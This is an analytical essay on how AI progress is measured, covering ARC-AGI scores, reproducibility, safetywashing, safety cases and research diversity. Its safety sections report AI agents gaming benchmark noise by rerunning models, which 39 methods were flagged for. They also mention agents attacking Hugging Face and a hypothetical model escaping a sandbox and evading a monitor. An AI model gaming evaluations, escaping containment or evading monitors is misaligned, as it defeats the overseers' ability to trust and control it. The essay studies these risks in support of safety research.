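By 2026 it had become common to report what finished models cost to run. The *Leaderboard* from ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of reasoning tests and is separate from the Alignment Research Center, plots each system's score against its cost per task. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives scores and prices from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and cost several dollars more per task, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32 at about a thirteenth of Gemini's cost.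 Of these three, only Opus 5.5 is not on the Pareto surface, because Gemini cost less and scored higher, though only by one point.

These figures give much less information than Schwartz and colleagues asked for. They are prices, which a company can set above or below its own costs, and they don't show how much it spent on training or failed experiments. Researchers also disagree on what to count. A 2025 systematic review, also called *Green AI*, lists definitions based on computation, energy use and environmental effects over a system's whole life.

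A cost measure can reward a result that sets no record for accuracy. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde, an independent researcher, describes training a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, then using it on ARC Prize's first set of visual puzzles. The best entry in the 2024 contest had already reached 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). Vakde reports his score and cost himself, and the 67 cents includes the training but not his earlier experiments.

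### Generality as efficient learning

The puzzles are based on a theory of intelligence from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can give a system as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or practice. The paper defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew at the start (its priors), how much it practised (its experience), and how different the new situations are from those it practised on (generalization difficulty).

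Chollet's formal version separates the learner from what it produces. The learner generates a "skill program", such as one that plays a particular video game. The skill program acts in the game, and the learner uses the score and other feedback to generate a better program. After training, a tester freezes the last program and runs it on new levels. Suppose two learners start with the same knowledge and both produce programs that win 90% of new levels, but one practised on 20 levels and the other on 20,000. They tie on accuracy, but the first learner scores much higher on Chollet's measure.

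To compare AI fairly with people, he wants tests that assume only the knowledge humans are born with. Drawing on developmental psychology, he lists this knowledge as basic ideas about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry. The tests should avoid words, arrows and games like chess, because some test-takers will have learned about them.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence can be reduced to it. Chollet doesn't claim his definition is the only true one, so this isn't a serious objection to using it. A bigger difficulty is that the tester has to know how much prior knowledge and practice the system had, which outsiders don't know for a large language model.

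### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests are based on Chollet's definition. In the first two versions, a system sees a few example grids before and after a change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the third version in March. It consists of games with no instructions and no stated rules or goals. The system has to discover how each game works, and its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set the human baseline.

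The tests still have a task, a dataset and a metric, so they are benchmarks, and developers treated them that way. ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had changed their priorities to work on the puzzles by the end of 2024. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that four leading companies included ARC-AGI scores in the documents they published with new models in 2025. In the contest on the second version of ARC-AGI, the winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

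Scores on the third version also depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes down. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

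OpenAI had complained about the test conditions in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew long. Changing both settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its complaint is reasonable. A person playing these games remembers why they made the last move, and it is odd to measure how well a model learns while deleting much of what it has worked out.

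The standard harness treats every company's model alike, though, which is a good reason for ARC Prize to keep it. Astra's 62.7% on that harness is the better figure for comparing models, while its 99.9% is better for judging what a customer could do with it. Many reports mixed them up by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it did this too. The rise on the standard harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

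Memory seems to have mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra, with its reasoning effort set to "none", scored 96.7% in the harness with OpenAI's features, well above its best score in the standard harness.

A score of 99.9% also measures only part of what Chollet defined. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but this counts only its experience inside the games, not any relevant practice beforehand. The comparison also depends on which resource is measured. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a human brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, so people almost certainly still use far less energy.

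*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also objects that tests built around one kind of puzzle may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle. ARC Prize accepts a similar point. It says that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, that it is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and that it is now considering what the next tests should measure.

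### Reproducible results

Some measures apply to the research rather than to the system. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds of reproducibility. A result is reproducible if another group that rebuilds the method gets similar numbers despite different code and random seeds. An inference is reproducible if the conclusion also holds in a different experimental set-up. Suppose a new training method beats the old one by half a percentage point, but both methods' scores vary by a full point between seeds. One run of each is then weak evidence that the new method is better. Even if the lead holds over many seeds, the old method might score higher on another dataset, in which case the new one isn't better in general.

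Counting how often a finding holds up when the experiment is repeated would reward careful experiments, whereas a leaderboard can reward a lucky run. In *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) cite an analysis of prediction contests in which several winners led by less than the noise in the evaluation.

Reproducibility can't show that a finding matters, since a trivial result may repeat perfectly. It also favours researchers with money. Schwartz and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody could reproduce the best results of BERT-large, then a leading language model, on a single graphics card. Sometimes outsiders don't have the details they need to repeat a test. TNW reports that OpenAI's published hallucination rate for Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% and back after launch, and that two Stanford researchers couldn't find the number of test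 questions in OpenAI's documentation.

### Negative results

Karl and colleagues call a result negative when an experiment fails to show that a method predicts significantly better than existing ones. Their definition covers new methods that don't beat the record and established methods that do worse than expected.

The case for publishing such results is partly statistical. If 20 groups independently try a useless method, and each has a 5% chance of a lucky win, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. When only winners publish, readers see one success and no failures. Other groups may also waste time and computing power on the same method.

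Some failures are valuable in themselves. In 1994 Yoshua Bengio and others analysed why a type of neural network had trouble learning from events far back in a sequence. Three years later other researchers introduced long short-term memory, a network designed to address this problem.

A negative result may only mean that someone tuned the method badly or made a programming error. Karl and colleagues reply that successes can also depend on tuning and a favourable choice of data. That is true, but one sound experiment is enough to show that a method can work, while showing that it can't requires a thorough search of the ways it might. Their criteria for judging negative results partly address this problem, because they include whether the failure was surprising and how well the researchers explained it. Karl and colleagues also disclose that some of their own papers were rejected for uncompetitive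 results, and they want negative results to remain a minority of publications.

### Predicting a result before the run

Researchers can also judge a theory by how well it predicts experimental results. The natural score is the gap between the prediction and the result, so correctly predicting a failure counts as much as correctly predicting a record result.

The best-known examples in deep learning are scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as its size, data or computing power grows. In the simplest form, each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by the same factor. If the loss is 4.0 with one unit of computing power and 3.6 with ten, the factor is 0.9, and the predicted loss with 1,000 units is 4.0 × 0.9³, or about 2.9. A team can make this forecast before paying for the large run. Nguyen also mentions theories of infinitely wide networks, which predict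 how the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) changes with the size of a real network.

Both have worked at much larger scales than those at which researchers developed them, but Nguyen considers them exceptions. Most predictions in deep learning hold only in closely related settings, and no theory reliably predicts when a network will fail on unfamiliar inputs. Scaling laws predict the loss without explaining why it falls. A field that rewarded only accurate forecasts might collect many such regularities without knowing what causes them.

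### Ideas as the unit of value

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, wants to judge research by its ideas, meaning claims about how or why a system behaves as it does. An idea should predict a "signature", a pattern that researchers could observe in real models, and they should then design an experiment to look for that pattern. The argument has four main premises:

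1. A benchmark gain seldom shows which mechanism produced it, and small changes to the test can reverse a ranking.
2. Theorems about idealised networks seldom predict anything that researchers can observe in real ones.
3. A clear idea does make such predictions, and a modest experiment can often test them.
4. Reviewers who expect huge experiments or elaborate proofs shut out researchers with little money, and the field loses simple ideas that others could have built on.

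The first premise is well supported, including by the SuperGLUE re-rankings. The second is true of much theory but has exceptions, one of which Diaz-Rodriguez uses as an example. The theory of infinitely wide networks implies that a real network behaves almost like a much simpler linear model early in training, and that the match improves as the network gets wider. Researchers looked for this pattern and found it.

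The third premise is the weakest. His main illustration, which is hypothetical, tests the idea that a language model's attention mechanism makes it stick more closely to a topic as the prompt gets longer. The evidence is that the model's output becomes more similar to the prompt as the prompt grows from 10 to 200 tokens (words or parts of words), while an older kind of network without attention, used as the control, doesn't show this pattern. But a longer prompt also contains more information about its topic, so any competent model might stay closer to it, whatever its mechanism. The older network may lack the pattern because it is a worse model. An increase in similarity therefore hardly favors attention over the added information as the explanation, although the lack of an increase would count against the attention idea.

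This is why it is easy to claim a new idea. Diaz-Rodriguez accepts a pattern that holds on average, with exceptions, which is sensible for noisy systems but makes a vague prediction easier to confirm. He also discusses the related worry that researchers may unconsciously design a test to favor the explanation they prefer, and answers that explicit signatures and controls can make such tests as rigorous as benchmarks. I agree, provided that rival explanations don't predict the same signature.

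Ideas are also hard to rank. If two ideas both pass good tests, the framework does not determine which is the greater advance. Participants at a workshop described in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) asked whether any metric could automatically separate papers with new ideas from papers that extend existing methods. Without such a metric, the field must again rely on organic evaluation, despite its delays.

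The fourth premise supports a different conclusion from the one Diaz-Rodriguez draws. Unequal resources are a reason not to demand a large experiment when a small one would settle the question, and many of his practical recommendations to reviewers amount to that. But unequal resources don't justify accepting weaker evidence, because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on who can afford to test it.

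### Benefits to people

None of these measures shows whether anyone is better off. Karl and colleagues contrast machine learning with medicine, where a drug that helps more people recover faster is clearly a success. They cite a review of machine learning models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course. The reviewers identified 2,212 studies, examined the 62 that passed their quality screening, and found no clinically useful model. The field would look very productive if judged by its activity, even though its best papers had not yet helped patients.

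An outcome measure compares what happens to people with and without a system, and the result depends on which people it includes. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use the example of automated customer service. Suppose a phone system saves a company four minutes of staff time per call but adds six minutes to each caller's time. The company's accounts show a gain, but staff and callers together lose two minutes per call. *Progressing Towards Responsible AI* (2020) argues that judgements of AI progress are already starting to include privacy, fairness and transparency. These matter to the people affected, but a fair and transparent diagnostic model can still be useless to a doctor.

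Outcomes also take a long time to appear and depend on much besides the research. A hospital may ignore a good model because it doesn't fit how the staff work, or a company may profit from a mediocre one by marketing it well. In 1994, the analysis of why networks forget distant events would have earned no credit under an outcome measure, because it offered nothing that a patient or customer could use.

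## Measuring progress in safety separately from capability

Outcomes for patients and customers take years to appear, so developers who want to show that a model is safe usually report test scores. These can rise without any work on safety. TruthfulQA, for example, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A larger model trained on more text has learned more facts and will probably answer more of these questions correctly, even if nobody has tried to make it more honest. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

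### How much of a safety score is capability

Ren and colleagues first gave each model a single capability score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of mathematics, logic, general knowledge and similar abilities, and rescaled each test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then finds the weights w that spread the models out as far as possible (the squares of the weights must add up to 1). A model's capability score is the weighted sum of its rescaled results b:

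capability score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₂b₁₂

With only two tests whose scores tend to rise and fall together, both weights would be about 0.71, so a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41. In the real data, a single score computed this way accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. For n models without ties, it is:

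ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both rankings except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%. The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety test with a similar figure measures little that they don't. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. They scored every test so that higher means safer:

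| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answer people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| GCG | Refusing harmful requests that carry a string of text optimised to trick the model | −28.4% |
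| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it in experiments on supervising models that know more than their supervisors. Scores on around half of the safety tests in the study correlated closely with capability. More capable models did better on tests of knowing what is right but not on tests of behaving well, and more capable chat models were more sycophantic. The WMDP result follows from the scoring, because WMDP is a knowledge test on which a lower score counts as safer. Still, it shows that a model can improve on many safety tests while becoming more dangerous in the wrong hands.

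Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, shows how a formula can let capability in. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, is the sum of two terms. If a model is always confident to degree c and is right a fraction p of the time, the score is:

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always certain but right only 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better (lower) score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure based on the first term alone correlated at 20.1%.

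A safety gain can be real even if it correlates highly with capability. More capable models may hold fewer misconceptions, for example, and Ren and colleagues conclude that in such cases safety researchers should work on problems that bigger models won't solve. But a correlation between rankings doesn't measure how much safer the models become. If three models of increasing capability leak a secret in 5%, 4% and 3% of conversations, the correlation is perfect, yet the most capable model still leaks far too often. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at how steeply a safety score rises with capability.

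Safety scores may also correlate with capability because the companies with the most capable models do the most safety training. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because TruthfulQA still had a 69.7% correlation with capability among base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants.

Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory, which reasons from possible future dangers to research problems, counterproductive for guiding safety research, but their data don't support that claim. They measured alignment with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which reward answers that people like, and they accept that these tests may miss the dangerous cases that theorists worry about. The correlations could just mean that popularity is a poor test of alignment. The team did apply its criticism to its own work, however. Dan Hendrycks, who led the framing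 of the study, helped create ETHICS and ImageNet-A, and both turned out to track capability closely.

One remedy is to compare safety methods on the same model, so that capability can't explain the difference. Ren and colleagues doubt that such a convention would last. The bias test BBQ includes a set of unambiguous questions as a control, but Google has reported results on them as a safety metric. Scores on those questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability.

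### Whether safety questions have fixed answers

*There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that better tests would solve only part of the problem, because questions about safety differ in kind from questions about capability.

They assume that the task fixes the answer to a capability question. A photograph either contains a bird or it doesn't, and the rules of Go are settled before play begins. This is mostly right, though people have to settle some capability questions too, such as which label to count as correct when an ImageNet photograph has several plausible ones.

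The next premise is that no task determines whether a system is aligned, interpretable or safe. People have to work out the standards, and so far they disagree. Lotfi and colleagues cite conflicting definitions of alignment and a proof that, under reasonable assumptions, some fairness criteria can't all be met at once.

Password leaks don't fit this premise well. Suppose a company gives a customer-service model a password and tells it never to reveal it. A program can search every reply for the password, and the result is as definite as that of a game of Go. People had to decide that the password should stay secret, but nobody disputes that decision. Judging whether the model leaked the password is difficult only in borderline cases, such as when it gives a hint that lets someone guess.

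Flattery is easier to measure in some cases than in others. If a user claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model agrees, a program can mark the reply as wrong. But if the user shares a mediocre poem, people will disagree about how much praise is kind and how much is dishonest. The right amount may also depend on whether the user is a child or is about to pay to print a thousand copies.

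So people agree on the standard for some safety questions but not others, and the same is true of capability. A verdict on a whole system is harder, because someone has to decide how many leaked passwords are as bad as one piece of harmful flattery. The premise is true of that verdict, but not of many of the smaller questions that go into it.

Decades of use gave researchers confidence that higher capability scores go with real progress. In their last premise, Lotfi and colleagues argue that nobody has established this for safety scores. They conclude that the trust doesn't carry over, and that a field that selects research by safety scores may perfect whichever definition of safety happened to become popular first. It might also lose work that would later have helped in some unforeseen way (exaptation).

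This premise holds even where the standard is clear, such as that a model shouldn't attack computers without permission. When Anthropic assessed its models after a series of cybersecurity incidents, it reported that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Lotfi and colleagues' warning about trust therefore doesn't depend on their claim that safety questions are different in kind.

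### The measurement objection

Lotfi and colleagues consider the objection that safety needs more measurement rather than less. On this view, training models on human ratings of their answers succeeded because researchers could evaluate it, and arguing for less measurement could become an excuse for dropping rigour where it matters most.

In the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argue that anyone who wants researchers to take up a neglected problem has to turn it into a benchmark, preferably one with a single number, a clear maximum and enough examples to detect an improvement of 1%. They advise against relying on people to judge the results, because doing so suggests that nobody has a clear idea of what good performance is.

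Lotfi and colleagues reply that they want safety metrics too, but object to making them the dominant way of selecting research before anyone has shown that they track the goal. This reply is strong for flattery, because nobody has a well-formed idea of the right amount of praise, and choosing an amount for a benchmark would hide that. The reply is weaker for leaked passwords, because engineers can already count the leaks and would gain little by waiting. It is also unclear how researchers could come to trust a safety metric without using it widely, since that is how they came to trust capability metrics.

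### Automated research on failures that have scores

Once researchers can score a failure, AI agents can do much of the work of reducing it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that lowered language models' measured failure rates on sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its rules). But someone first had to choose a definition of political bias. Lotfi and colleagues cite an argument that true neutrality is impossible, because what looks neutral from one side looks biased from another.

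*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception, privacy violations and concealed uncertainty, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics card, received a score and tried again.

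Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A rise from 0.40 to 0.70 closes half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the fractions closed on k benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions and takes the kth root. A method that closes 0.8, 0.7 and 0 of three gaps has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring one benchmark. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

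This design largely prevents safetywashing. The agents had to improve a given model and couldn't copy answers from a stronger one, so a better score couldn't come from a bigger model. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The opposite problem, safety gained by losing capability, is harder to rule out. Anthropic says the fixes don't degrade capabilities, but the check was too coarse to establish this. It used 200 to 300 questions per test, and a method failed only if a score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. The instruction-following score fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues write that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability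 is unchanged.

Anthropic also reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues decline to treat their results as a direct comparison with people. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it is partly luck. The benchmarks had about 200 examples on average, and a score near 50% on a test of that size has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Some agents tried to exploit this noise by running the same model again in the hope of a higher score. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, including 26 that did this. None of the 39 became a reported result.

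The agents also stayed close to existing work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already in the literature. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, the winning method did much better in open-ended audits for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

Chen and colleagues don't claim that their results extend to research that is hard to supervise, or that the gains would persist after extensive further training on other tasks. They also point out that a failure nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to optimise.

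### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries.

Suppose a laboratory wants to show that a training run won't harm anyone outside it. It might claim that the model can't reach the internet, that a monitor would notice an escape, and that staff could stop the run in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as failed break-in attempts by experts, the monitor's record on staged escapes, and timed drills. If the model escapes in 1 run in 100 and the monitor misses 1 escape in 50, an unnoticed escape happens in 1 run in 5,000, provided the two failures are independent. But a model good enough to escape may also be good at avoiding the monitor. In a safety case, the laboratory has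 to justify the assumption of independence, which it could leave unexamined if it only had to list scores of 99% and 98% in a table.

OpenAI set out guidelines for safer training on 29 September 2026, two months after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in a task, and should use versions of the model in training to attack the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to hold it. They should also keep records that nobody can alter and run a live monitor that can pause training automatically. The guidelines still involve scores, since OpenAI wants developers to track whether models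 recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress.

OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines don't cover deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the plan would be enough but thought fully carrying it out would put the field "miles ahead" of where it was. In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

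Judging a safety case is a form of organic evaluation. Readers have to decide whether the argument holds, and they can't rank two cases as easily as two scores. A company usually writes the case for its own model, so it has a reason to play down the weakest claim. People also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the kind of question that Lotfi and colleagues say no task can answer. OpenAI hopes international standards will help by creating "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

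OpenAI's leaders have since proposed using capability scores to decide when a company must present such evidence. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. They would base the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Unless the other evaluations detected those gains, a model could become much more capable without its developer having to show that the safeguards were still adequate.

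## Why exploratory research does badly under a single measure

A benchmark rewards work on a goal that somebody has already turned into a score. In exploratory research, nobody can say at the start what the results will be, how they will be used or how long the work will take, so it may not improve a benchmark score for years. A field might reasonably accept that in return for fast progress on known goals. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often low-scoring ideas become important later, and on whether a field that ranks everything by one number would still have those ideas when it needed them.

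### The argument from exaptation

In biology, exaptation is the later use of a trait for a purpose other than the one it first served. Some of the bones in a mammal's middle ear, for example, once helped to work the jaw. Lotfi and colleagues apply the concept to research in the same paper that questions safety scores. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some ideas prove valuable for purposes that nobody foresaw.
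2. Such an idea has to survive until someone finds that purpose.
3. A field that selects work by a single measure tends to drop ideas that score badly on it now.
4. Such a field therefore loses some of the ideas it will later need.

AI research has often benefited from work done for other purposes. Engineers designed graphics cards to draw images quickly, and the cards later made large neural networks practical. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, works out how much each parameter contributed to an error. According to Lotfi and colleagues, its mathematical core appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis that was about rounding errors and didn't mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied such techniques to neural networks in 1974 while trying to model political forecasting, and the method became popular in machine learning more than a decade later. The Finnish thesis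 could not have earned any credit on an AI benchmark in 1970.

Some ideas need more help to survive than others. A theorem survives if a library keeps the paper. Riemann's geometry had no physical use in 1854, but it was available when Einstein needed it for general relativity sixty years later. Practical skills are easier to lose. Koch and Peterson describe training early neural networks as an art that took fiddling and repeated attempts, so it probably mattered that some people kept training them.

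Search algorithms give some support to the claim that relying on a single measure discards useful ideas. Joel Lehman, who worked on the exaptation paper, published novelty search with Kenneth Stanley in 2011. Suppose a program has to evolve a robot that can escape from a maze. It makes many random variants, keeps the best, varies those and repeats. If "best" means closest to the exit, and the exit is just behind a wall, the robots soon end up stuck against that wall, because any robot that starts on the long way round scores worse. Novelty search instead keeps the robots that reach places no earlier robot has reached, regardless of how close they are to the exit. Once robots have explored the dead ends, the only new places left are on the route to the exit.

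Stanley and Lehman extended their case against fixed objectives in a 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. But research differs from their experiments with mazes and simulated robots. A maze has few places to go and a simulated robot can be tested quickly, while a research project can be new in endless ways, most of them useless, and each takes months or years to try. Lotfi and colleagues also mention quality-diversity algorithms, which keep the best performer of each kind. These are a more realistic model for a research field, but they still need a measure of performance.

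### Four ideas that had to wait

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, researchers moved from neural networks to support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by as wide a margin as possible. Lotfi and colleagues say that support vector machines seemed stronger on the benchmarks of the time, and call the shift locally rational but misleading. Other reasons, according to Koch and Peterson, were that neural networks were not guaranteed to find the best solution and were slow to train on the computers of the day. Researchers who weighed theory and training time alongside accuracy therefore had even more reason to abandon neural networks than those who looked only at scores. The field returned to neural networks after a benchmark win in 2012.

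Lotfi and colleagues write that the long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, gathered citations slowly for a decade and later powered voice assistants. This is a case of delayed recognition rather than exaptation, because the network was doing what its inventors had designed it to do, learning from events far back in a sequence.

Neural machine translation also existed by 1997, but statistical systems stayed ahead until about 2014. They had years of tuning and shared software behind them, which a neural system had to match before it could compete. Lotfi and colleagues accept that neural translation eventually proved better on benchmarks, and claim only that benchmarks can delay such a change. Computers and datasets were also inadequate for most of that period, so nobody can say how much of the seventeen-year delay was due to benchmarks.

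The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks described two networks, one that makes images and one that tries to distinguish them from real ones. It did not claim to beat existing methods. Lotfi and colleagues quote a reviewer who thought it "may not yet be quite strong enough for NIPS" (now NeurIPS). The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. Because it was accepted without a record score, it is a poor example of an idea being rejected for failing to do well on a measure.

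All four ideas survived and succeeded at roughly what their inventors had built them for. That makes them weak evidence that a single measure eliminates ideas, or that the uses it misses are ones nobody foresaw. But their history is good evidence that early results can be a bad guide to an idea's value for a decade or more.

The attention mechanism is a better example of exaptation. Researchers developed it for translation, and others built the transformer around it. AlphaFold2 uses adapted versions of these designs to predict protein shapes, work that led to a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Lotfi and colleagues credit computational linguists, who for decades kept a separate community with its own standards. But translation researchers used benchmarks too, as Lotfi and colleagues show in their account of neural translation. So this case supports having several communities with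 different tests, which is compatible with a lot of benchmarking.

### How a community should divide its effort

None of these cases shows how much effort a field should spend on ideas that currently look worse. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, approaches this question with a story about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building can solve this particular problem, so the community still hasn't found the structure, even though each chemist chose sensibly.

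Suppose ten researchers can work on method A or method B. If all ten work on A, they succeed with probability 0.60. If two of them move to B, A's chance falls only to 0.55, because the ninth and tenth researchers were adding little, and B has a chance of 0.20. The field fails only if both methods fail, so its chance of success is:

1 − (0.45 × 0.80) = 0.64

The field does better with two researchers on method B, even though B is much less likely to work, as long as their chance of success is at least about 0.11.

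The calculation assumes that the methods succeed or fail independently. If B could work only where A also works, the field's chance would fall to 0.55, and moving the two researchers would be a mistake. If B could work only where A fails, the chance would rise to 0.75. Kitcher assumes that the methods never both succeed, to simplify the algebra. A second approach is therefore most useful when it would fail for different reasons than the first. A slightly different neural network trained on the same data adds less protection than a method that needs little data.

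Kitcher also derives the best split for cases where each extra researcher adds less than the one before. Suppose that n researchers on method A succeed with probability a(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ), where a is the chance with unlimited effort and k is how quickly extra people help. Method B has the same form with b in place of a. Out of N researchers, the number who should work on A is:

n = (kN + ln a − ln b) / 2k

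With ten researchers, k = 0.3, a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, about six should work on A and four on B. If b is only 0.06, about nine should work on A and one on B, although this gains only half a percentage point over putting all ten on A. The case for splitting is stronger when the workforce is large, when a few people can make quick progress, or when the methods are about equally promising.

A researcher can work on an idea without believing it. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical calculations seemed to rule out Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move. Kitcher thinks it was good for geology that Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on it. *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters* (Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris, 2025) defines the value of pursuing an idea as the expected value of what researchers would learn minus the expected cost of the work. By this definition,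 an idea that is probably wrong can still be worth pursuing if it takes little work to test or would open up a new area. A high benchmark score shows that a method works well now, which is a reason to use it but only part of a reason to work on it.

### Credit for being first and credit for the best score

Nobody assigns researchers to methods, but Kitcher points out that ambition can draw some of them to B. Suppose that whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. With all ten researchers on A, each has a 0.06 chance of the prize. With eight on A and two on B, each person on A has a chance of about 0.07 and each person on B has 0.10, ignoring the possibility that both methods succeed. Although B is the worse method, it gives each researcher a better chance of the prize because fewer people are using it.

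Science rewards whoever makes a discovery first, however close the others were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens explains this rule as a way of spreading effort across research programmes to the greatest benefit of society.

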